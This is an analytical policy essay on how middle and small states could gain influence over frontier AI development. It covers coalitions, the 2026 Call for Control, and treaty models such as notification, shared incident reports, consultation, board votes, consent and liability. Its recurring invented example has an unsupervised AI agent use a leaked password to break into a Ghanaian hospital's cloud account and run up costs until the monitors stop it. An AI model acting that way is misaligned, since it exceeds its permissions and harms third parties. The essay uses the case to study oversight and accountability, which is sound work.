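*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country that avoids American and Chinese models may fall behind economically and militarily, but one that adopts them becomes dependent, because the supplier's government can restrict the service, hold back the best versions or exploit the data. Dependency weakens a country's say in decisions about AI autonomy, because a government that fears losing access to a model will hesitate to complain about how the company runs it.

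### A frontier model of their own

The blueprint's 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the Panel. They propose that middle-sized economies with substantial AI resources, which they call "AI bridge powers", build frontier models together. They cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

The case for pooling is that training a model costs roughly the same however many people use it, so ten countries that share one training run can each pay a tenth. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

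These states would have to close a large gap in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, one-fifteenth of the American share. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 between them. The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose data cover only some of the world's large computing clusters, so the shares are more reliable than the totals.

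Five planned EU "gigafactories" would add at least 500,000 chips by 2027. That is more than six times what the six smaller G7 countries had, but less than half the American count for 2025, although newer chips are more powerful. The blueprint also projects rising costs:

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
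| Leading computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would therefore pay for about one leading cluster at 2028 prices. Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers can't match American spending in the short term. They hope to compensate by using better methods, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, and by specialising in reliable AI for industries that need to trust it.

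Their argument about talent is weaker than it looks. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure would include a French researcher who has spent 15 years in California and may not want to leave.

They are also inconsistent about the main alternative, using open-weight models that others release. They write in one place that such models lag more than six months behind the closed frontier, and in another that some lag by only three months in certain capabilities. If the lag is three months, a partnership that might also end up slightly behind the frontier is a very expensive way to catch up. Their better argument against relying on open models is that governments may stop companies from releasing them once they become dangerous enough.

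Canada is partly acting on its own. Global News reports that it plans to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere and that Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else." If the figure is in Canadian dollars, it would roughly cover one leading training run at the blueprint's 2026 price.

A new frontier developer may also add to the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 2% chance of a severe loss of control in a given year. The chance of at least one such loss is 5.9%, and a fourth developer with the same risk raises it to 7.8%. To keep the combined chance at 5.9%, the fourth would have to use its influence to get the others to cut their risk by about a third, to 1.3% each. Abecassis and colleagues expect members to gain more weight in global AI governance, so that much influence is possible.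 But the newcomer would also be under pressure to hurry because it would start from behind.

The members of such a partnership would become developer states too. An AI agent from a partnership based in Paris and Montreal could break into a government ministry in Malawi, and Malawi would then want a warning from France.

### The Call for Control

Most of the governments that want more influence have chosen a cheaper course than building a model. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week. Its text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three demands:

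1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
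3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first demand could reach much further than it seems to. If "deployment" includes using a model inside the company, the four-day run in California would require testing beforehand. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the word to mean only public release, and under that reading the run would not require testing. The signatories also don't say who would make the testing mandatory.

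The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement binds nobody, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency. The statement also does not ask for a pause or slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. He left the form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

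Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries:

- in Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain;
- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Kazakhstan and Singapore;
- in the Middle East and its borders with Europe: Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
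- in Africa: Kenya and South Africa;
- in the Americas: Canada.

The absentees included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, Italy and Poland. Stubb told Politico that he hoped to build enough momentum for the United States and China to join. By 22 October, 30 countries and the Commission supported the appeal, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026), but the United States and China were not among them.

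### What followed

The Norwegian and Finnish leaders held an online meeting on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, though taking part does not mean a country has signed. Experts from interested states are now to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

Two governments made practical proposals. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot in which interested countries would securely share reports of AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do. He wants to learn from the pilot before moving to a wider framework, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed opening the international network of AI safety institutes to every willing country. He also wanted countries to recognise one another's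 safety evaluations, so that a ministry without its own testers could rely on a test done in Singapore, for example.

Neither proposal needs American consent. But a pilot among these governments would collect only what those governments and their companies had noticed, and Australia had noticed nothing before OpenAI's email. The pilot would work much better if the frontier companies reported to it too.

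Some companies did make promises at a separate meeting that Macron organised on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI safety. They promised to disclose the known risks of their models, admit qualified independent evaluators, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to shut models down. The governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Both sides agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository.

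BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. All except France had signed the Call for Control at its launch. Global News also lists Japan. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, but Google and Meta did not. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US treasury secretary attended.

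The French research centre CeSIA, some of whose staff helped write the bridge-powers blueprint, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the commitments but they would never work without regulators to follow up on them.

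### Whether the coalition has moved anyone

The companies' signatures in Paris are the closest thing to a concession, but it is doubtful that the Call for Control produced them. On 12 September, nine days before the governments asked for independent evaluation, Dario Amodei had proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI had agreed to match the commitment. OpenAI also already had a stop order that took effect within seconds. On these points, the governments were asking for what two of the leading companies had already offered.

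The companies may have had their own reasons to make these promises. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that some critics suspect they want to limit competition or to rein in spending before selling shares to the public. If so, the companies could change their promises when those reasons change. None of the governments in Paris is known to have threatened a penalty for breaking the promises.

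Developer states show even less sign of movement. The United States and China announced their incident channel four days after the Call for Control, but they had their own reasons and left the Call's signatories out. The treasury secretary's presence in Paris shows that the United States was willing to listen, perhaps a little more than it had been in Geneva.

The coalition may gain influence through the next G20 presidency, which Britain holds in 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI near the top of the agenda and broker a global agreement. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had already called for more involvement by the G7 and the G20. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could put the Call's demands to them directly, though it has not signed the Call.

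On the bargaining view, the coalition has not yet tried to bargain. Its members asked for three things and threatened no penalty for refusal. Yet they include the European Commission, which can fine a frontier company billions of euros, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. If the Commission required companies to report intrusions abroad to the affected governments as well as to Brussels, Kenya would benefit from the bargaining power that the EU's market provides. The Commission would probably need new legislation, and it would be using Europe's leverage for people who can't vote in Europe.

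### States with little to withhold

None of the 20 original countries is a low-income country by the World Bank's classification. Sierra Leone's leader took part in the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color, but the country is not on BetaKit's list of signatories. Sierra Leone has a small market, little spare electricity and few experts, so if it turned down a frontier model, the company would lose little.

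Such states have some bargaining power because the United States and China compete for them. A government can seek better terms from Washington by considering a Chinese model, or from Beijing by considering an American one. Both countries also want its vote at the UN. But a finance minister with one favour to ask will usually ask for debt relief or cheaper medicine rather than a 48-hour warning about AI agents, even if the country's hospitals would be among the slowest to recover from an intrusion.

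A coalition can help these states or shut them out. If its members share incident reports only among themselves, a hospital in Freetown may remain vulnerable to an attack that Oslo and Singapore have already learned to block. Members would have a reason to keep some reports confidential, and a more self-interested reason to limit sharing, since a benefit reserved for members attracts new ones. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping would then apply to the coalition, even though most of its members are not developer states. The Call's signatories have promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and they could start by warning any government whose systems are at risk, whether or not it has signed.

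## What forms a say could take, and whether they could work

A government with no frontier AI company on its territory could get anything from a phone call after an incident to a veto over an AI run before it starts. Governments have tried most of these arrangements for reactors, canals, aircraft or hazardous waste, so there are rules and records to compare. AI differs from these because a company can copy a model in hours and change it within days.

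One invented example can illustrate every form of say. A company in California wants its agent to spend a week renting cheap computing time for a research project, with internet and payment access and without anyone approving each step. The agent starts on Monday. On Tuesday it finds a leaked password, gets into the cloud account of a hospital in Accra and runs up a bill of $30,000. The company's monitors catch this on Thursday, and staff stop the run.

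### Notice after an incident

The closest precedent for a duty to warn is the convention on notification of nuclear accidents that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government acknowledged it only on the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force a month later. It has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

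The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to "forthwith notify" any country an accident may physically affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly add what it knows about the cause and the likely course of the release. Every member must keep a contact point available at all hours, which would have helped with Australia's unread email. The agency passes the warning on to any state at risk, including those that never joined.

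The convention has weak points. It covers only releases that could matter for radiological safety in another country, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether a release qualifies. A member can also opt out of binding dispute settlement. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source.

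If an AI version set a 48-hour limit, Ghana would hear about the Accra hospital by Saturday. Officials would learn which account the agent had used, when and for what. The hospital could then change its passwords, dispute the bill and save its records. The warning would come too late to affect the run, although a company that expects to give such warnings may watch payments more closely beforehand.

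The Soviet authorities soon knew that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, and Sweden could check with its own instruments. Neither OpenAI nor Australia noticed the Medicare breach at the time. An agent can also reach forty countries in an afternoon, so a company's notice about one has to list accounts, server addresses and times instead of a single location. If the company has already replaced the model, the recipient needs to know whether an older copy is still running somewhere.

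### Shared incident reports

A warning sent only to Ghana does not help a hospital in Lima with the same weakness. Aviation addresses this problem by sharing the findings of accident investigations. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can send representatives. The investigators look for causes and do not assign blame.

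The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that countries that do not build a technology can act on its dangers before the regulator in the country that does. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. Ethiopia could not read the flight recorders itself and sent them to France.

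They could do so because an airliner needs permission to land. An AI agent doesn't, so the same information would give Ghana less power.

In the example, the Accra report would reach other governments and developers within a few weeks. Hospitals in Lima could then close the same gap, and a rival company might cap its own agent's spending. Ghana could also benefit from reports made before the run. If another developer had reported a near miss with a payment account that spring, the California company might have required approval for payments from the start.

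Reports on AI may become outdated quickly, because a company may replace a model before anyone finishes writing about it. By contrast, the 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and everyone was discussing the same aircraft throughout. Reports about permissions, test environments and monitoring should stay useful longer than reports about one model's quirks, and several of the 2026 failures involved a faulty test environment.

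### Access for independent evaluators

Both kinds of report come after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, but evaluators could look for the weakness before Monday. They might run the agent in a mock marketplace, plant a leaked password and see whether the monitors detect it. If the monitors track web traffic but not payments, the company can fix them or remove the agent's access to the payment account.

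What Ghana would learn depends on whom the evaluators report to. If they report only to the company's board, Ghana learns nothing, although its hospital may be safer. If they can send a short summary to other governments, Ghana learns that someone tested the payment controls, what failed and whether the company fixed it, but it still couldn't stop the run.

IAEA inspectors are the usual precedent for international inspection of AI companies. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from outside the agency or to disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. A company could show an inspector bound by such rules things it would never send to 193 governments. The inspectors' record is mixed. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and states agreed on wider inspection rights afterwards. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced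 inspectors.

Nuclear inspections are a limited precedent for frontier AI, where inspectors would need to check the leading states. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, so nuclear inspectors mostly check countries without nuclear weapons.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but sealing a model would not work because someone could copy it onto another machine without changing the original. A test result also applies to one version with one set of permissions, so it may be out of date within a week if the company updates the agent. That is a good reason for evaluators to stay inside the company and examine its controls continuously, instead of visiting before a release.

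### Consultation before the decision

The Espoo Convention, which European and North American states adopted in Finland in 1991, deals with projects that may damage a neighbour's environment. UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the amended text from the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires the following steps:

1. The state planning the project notifies any state it may affect, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public.
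2. The affected state replies by a deadline if it wants to take part.
3. The planning state sends its environmental assessment, and people in the affected area abroad can comment on equal terms with people at home.
4. The two governments discuss alternatives, including dropping the project, and ways to reduce the harm.
5. The planning state takes "due account" of all this, makes the decision itself and sends its reasons.

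A state that believes it should have received a notice can demand information. If the two sides disagree about the risk, either can ask an inquiry commission for advice. Romania did so over a shipping canal that Ukraine was building in the Danube delta. In 2006 the commission found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The convention's members later declared Ukraine in breach, but ships still use the canal. In 2019 the members found that Belarus had broken the rules over a nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. Belarus started the first reactor the following year.

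These are the disputes that became famous. In many quieter cases, consultation may have led to changes such as a moved road or an added filter, which would leave far less of a record. But a determined government can clearly go ahead despite objections.

For the AI example, governments would have to consult months earlier about a category, such as agents with payment accounts that run unsupervised for more than a day. Ghana might reply that many of its hospitals share passwords, which the company in California didn't know. It could ask that a person approve every payment above $500. If the United States and the company agreed, a staff member would see the Accra hospital's bill on Tuesday and could ask why it was paying for AI research. If they refused, Ghana would at least be told why.

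Copying the Espoo rules word for word would fail for several reasons:

- They apply only to projects that need a public authority's decision, and no American authority has to approve a company's internal runs.
- They treat a "major change" to a project as a new project, so a company that updated its agent every month might never finish consulting.
- They exclude effects "exclusively of a global nature", which might leave out the worst kinds of loss of control.
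- They let states withhold commercial secrets and information that could harm national security.

An AI agreement could avoid restarting consultations with every new model version by covering an agent's permissions instead. The company could then change the model without consulting governments again, as long as the agent's access, spending limit and length of run stayed within what they had discussed. It would still have to consult them if the new model was much more capable.

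The *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991) took more than six years to enter into force and has 45 parties, according to the treaty record on vLex. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

### A share of the votes on a board

States that want more than a chance to be heard often point to the governing boards of the IAEA and ICAO. Both boards reserve some seats for the technically leading countries and let other countries rotate through the rest. The table draws on the IAEA's statute and ICAO's list of the council its members elected in September 2025.

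| | IAEA Board of Governors | ICAO Council |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 36 |
| Leading states | 13 in practice: the ten "most advanced" in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced in any region that has none of the ten | 10, for states "of chief importance in air transport" |
| Other states | 22, mostly by regional quota | 12 for large contributions to air navigation facilities, 14 for regional balance |
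| Who chooses the leading states | The outgoing board | All member states, by vote |
| Length of term | One year for leading states, two for the others | Three years |

Each member of either board has one vote and no veto. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against. The vote did not make Iran comply. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

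Leading states can lose their seats on ICAO's Council. According to ICAO, each country at its assembly has one vote in each of the three Council elections. infolotnicze.pl's *ICAO Assembly Elects New Council for Three-year Term* lists Russia among the leading states elected in 2013. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is not on the 2025 list.

The IAEA's leading members have much safer seats on its board, and other states have complained about this since before the agency existed. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history based on the agency's archives, Mayhew (2026) quotes an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation". Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be the most advanced to prove it. By 1969 the United States itself was describing the holders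 of the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members".

The agency has found it very hard to correct the regional balance of its board. In 1977 Africa had 25 of the 109 member states, or 23%, but only 15% of the board's seats. Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board, but that amendment had still not entered into force in 2026. Nuclear technology spreads slowly enough for an agency to keep working despite such delays. The ranking of AI developers can change within a year, so a board of the "most advanced" AI states might soon have the wrong members.

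States would also have reason to fight over the definition of a leading AI state. If a board reserved ten seats for such states, the United States and China would take two, and perhaps eight would go to countries that build no frontier AI. Mayhew describes an IAEA expert group in the 1990s that found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weigh them. Members of an AI board would have the same disagreement over how to weigh computing power, researchers, companies and users.

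Neither the IAEA nor ICAO votes on individual reactors or flights. The IAEA applies its safety standards to a country's own nuclear operations only if the country asks. ICAO's council can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, but a country can depart from it if it gives notice of the difference.

An AI board that followed this pattern might adopt a standard, months before the week-long run, that agents need approval for payments above $500. It would not vote on the run itself. Ghana would learn of the proposed standard when the board circulated it. Ghana might hold a seat and vote, or ask another West African country to speak for it. If the United States gave notice that it would not apply the standard, the company could still run the agent as planned.

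### Consent from every state

A right to refuse can work when one identifiable country receives the risk. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, an exporter of hazardous waste needs written consent from the destination country and normally from any country the waste passes through. The convention hasn't ended illegal dumping, but it gives a government a clear legal reason to turn a ship away. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it.

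A company running an AI agent with internet access cannot say in advance whether the agent will affect a particular country, such as Ghana. To give every affected country a say before the run, it would have to consult every country.

Suppose each of the 193 UN members has a 1% chance of objecting by mistake to a run that is in fact safe. Perhaps an official misreads the notice or confuses two models. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99 multiplied by itself 193 times, or about 14%. The chance of at least one objection is therefore:

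1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

To bring this down to 5%, each state would have to make such a mistake less than once in 3,700 decisions, and no government office is that reliable.

Treating the states' errors as independent is a simplification, because governments copy their allies, share advisers and read the same reports. If all 193 states relied on ten evaluation centres, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of a mistaken objection would fall to about 10%. If they all relied on one centre, it would fall to 1%, but that centre would then effectively hold the veto.

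The calculation also leaves out strategic objections. A government could agree to the run only in return for debt relief, or block it to help a rival company. Including such objections would raise the figure.

One strength of unanimous consent is that any one state can block a dangerous run. Even if each state has only a 5% independent chance of spotting the flaw, at least one will almost certainly spot it. But that state can also report the flaw in a consultation, and the company can then check whether the state is right.

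### Majority and weighted votes

Under majority voting, one state that objects by mistake can't block a decision alone. Ninety-seven of the 193 states would have to make the same mistake, which is practically impossible if each has an independent 1% chance of making it.

A majority vote among states works well only if most voters know something about the question. If each state has a 60% chance of judging a run correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, perhaps because all of them received a misleading summary, the majority will be right about 8% of the time. Most governments cannot yet assess a frontier model, so they would often copy an ally's vote or rely on the company's own account.

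Weighted votes could give more influence to states with more knowledge or more at stake, but each measure favours somebody:

- By computing power, the United States would have a majority on its own.
- By population, India and China would together have about 35% of the votes.
- By exposure to harm, Ghana might do well, but nobody has an agreed way to measure exposure.

The required majority matters as much as the voting weights. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes. The most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone.

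The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a better model for a divided membership. To tighten its limits on a controlled chemical, members need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus, perhaps partly because each group knows it needs the other.

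For AI, a rule of this kind might require a majority of the ten leading AI states and a majority of the rest. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

### Compensation as a separate remedy

Compensation gives a state no part in the decision, but it can be combined with any of the other rights. The 1972 Space Liability Convention requires a state to pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to it. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up. The Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. It paid other countries nothing for damage from the Chernobyl accident, which no such treaty covered.

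Under a similar rule for AI, Ghana could present the hospital's bill to the US government without suing in California or proving that the company had been careless. The government could then recover the money from the company, and would have a reason to find out beforehand which companies were taking such risks.

Everyone knew who had launched the satellite, but the hospital might not know whose model was behind the AI agent that had used its account. If somebody in a third country had downloaded an open-weight model and altered it, governments would have to decide whether the original developer's state, the user's state or nobody should pay. A fund to which all developers contributed could pay the hospital before anyone had settled who was responsible.

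### Current proposals for an international institution

The text from the President of Finland asks UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to explore a new institution that would convene states at capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister has compared this institution to the IAEA, Anews reports, and the UN Secretary-General has welcomed the idea, according to the Hindustan Times.

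Someone would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Companies now decide this themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra. If states rely on a company's announcement, the company can delay the meeting by delaying its tests. An institution with its own testers would avoid this problem, but it would cost more and need access to unreleased models.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) describe three forms an institution could take: a governance council, a mechanism to coordinate existing UN agencies, or a global observatory. They also propose a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. Norway's government funded the paper and later helped launch the Call for Control.

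Their timetable allows 24 months from the first consultations to a negotiated text. That is quick for the UN, but a frontier company may replace its best model several times in that period.

A different design would certify countries. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should check whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, much as ICAO audits how countries oversee aviation. Members would refuse AI products from countries that failed, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. The inspectors would examine laws and regulators, so they would need few of the companies' secrets. But the scheme would work only if the organisation were willing to fail the United States and its members then gave up American AI. Giving it up would probably be harder for a member like Ghana than losing Ghana's business would be for an American company.

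Embedded evaluators are the quickest option, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to them. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $24 million a year, assuming $400,000 per evaluator. Other states would benefit more if some evaluators came from outside the developer states and could send warnings abroad without asking the company first.

Regional evaluation centres would spread the skills more widely. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures that put the number of countries without their own AI computing hub at more than 150, and they suggest regional hubs with shared computing power. Northern Europe may be the easiest place to start. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).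 Norway is not known to have proposed a joint testing centre, and a Nordic centre would do little for Ghana unless it shared its results.

Bąk and colleagues want the Dialogue to have a permanent group on frontier risks, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. A small state could use the group to get a question tested without building a laboratory. They also want tests in local languages, which staff at a centre in California might overlook.

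The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Speed | Secrecy | Cost | Acceptance by developer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that convenes states at thresholds | Years to create, then weeks to call a meeting | Hard to keep if every state sees test details | Modest for meetings, high with its own testers | Possible if it only convenes; unlikely if it can forbid |
| Certification of countries | Years to create, but no wait before each run | Good | Moderate, plus lost trade if a country fails | Unlikely, since either main developer state could fail |
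| Embedded evaluators | Days, once inside | Good with few people and strict confidentiality | Low | Two American companies have agreed; a duty to warn foreign governments would be harder |
| Regional evaluation centres | Weeks for each test | Good for open-weight models, difficult for closed ones | High, though neighbours can share it | No consent needed for open-weight models, company consent needed for closed ones |

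The United States' record on these treaties suggests what it might accept. It joined the nuclear notification convention and sits on both boards, where its seat is reserved or reliably safe. It did not ratify Espoo or Basel, which can oblige a state to consult others or get their consent before it acts. A few treaties are limited evidence, but they fit the American position at the UN in September.

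### What a small state's regulator would need

A right on paper is worth little to a ministry that cannot use it, and the rights make very different demands.

| Right | What the regulator needs at home | What it could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A telephone that somebody answers at all hours, and a current list of contacts at hospitals, banks and power companies | Technical advice, but not the local contacts |
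| Shared reports | An analyst, secure storage and a rule that local victims report intrusions | Translations and summaries |
| Evaluators' findings | Someone who can read a test summary and notice what nobody tested | Nearly all the testing |
| Consultation | A lawyer, an engineer and knowledge of the country's own weak points | The engineer, from a regional centre |
| Votes | A diplomat at the board and a settled national position | Advice from neighbours on the board |
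| Consent | All of the above, for every run or category | Advice, but not the final decision |
| Compensation | Saved computer records and an estimate of the loss | Lawyers and investigators |

Even a telephone line needs staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times requires at least five employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness and holidays. A ministry with three people working on AI could ask the national police or the disaster agency to take the calls.

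Using a vote takes more expertise than the table suggests, because states rotate off the board. Elected members of the IAEA's board serve for two years and can't stand again immediately. Mayhew reports that in 1977 the average wait between turns for African countries was more than nine years. A country could easily train a good team for its term and have nobody left by the next one.

Under the Espoo rules, a state that does not answer the first notice in time loses its right to the assessment and the consultations. A state with a weak administration could lose these rights over a single unread email. An AI agreement could require the sender of a notice to reach a named official by telephone before treating silence as a decision not to take part.
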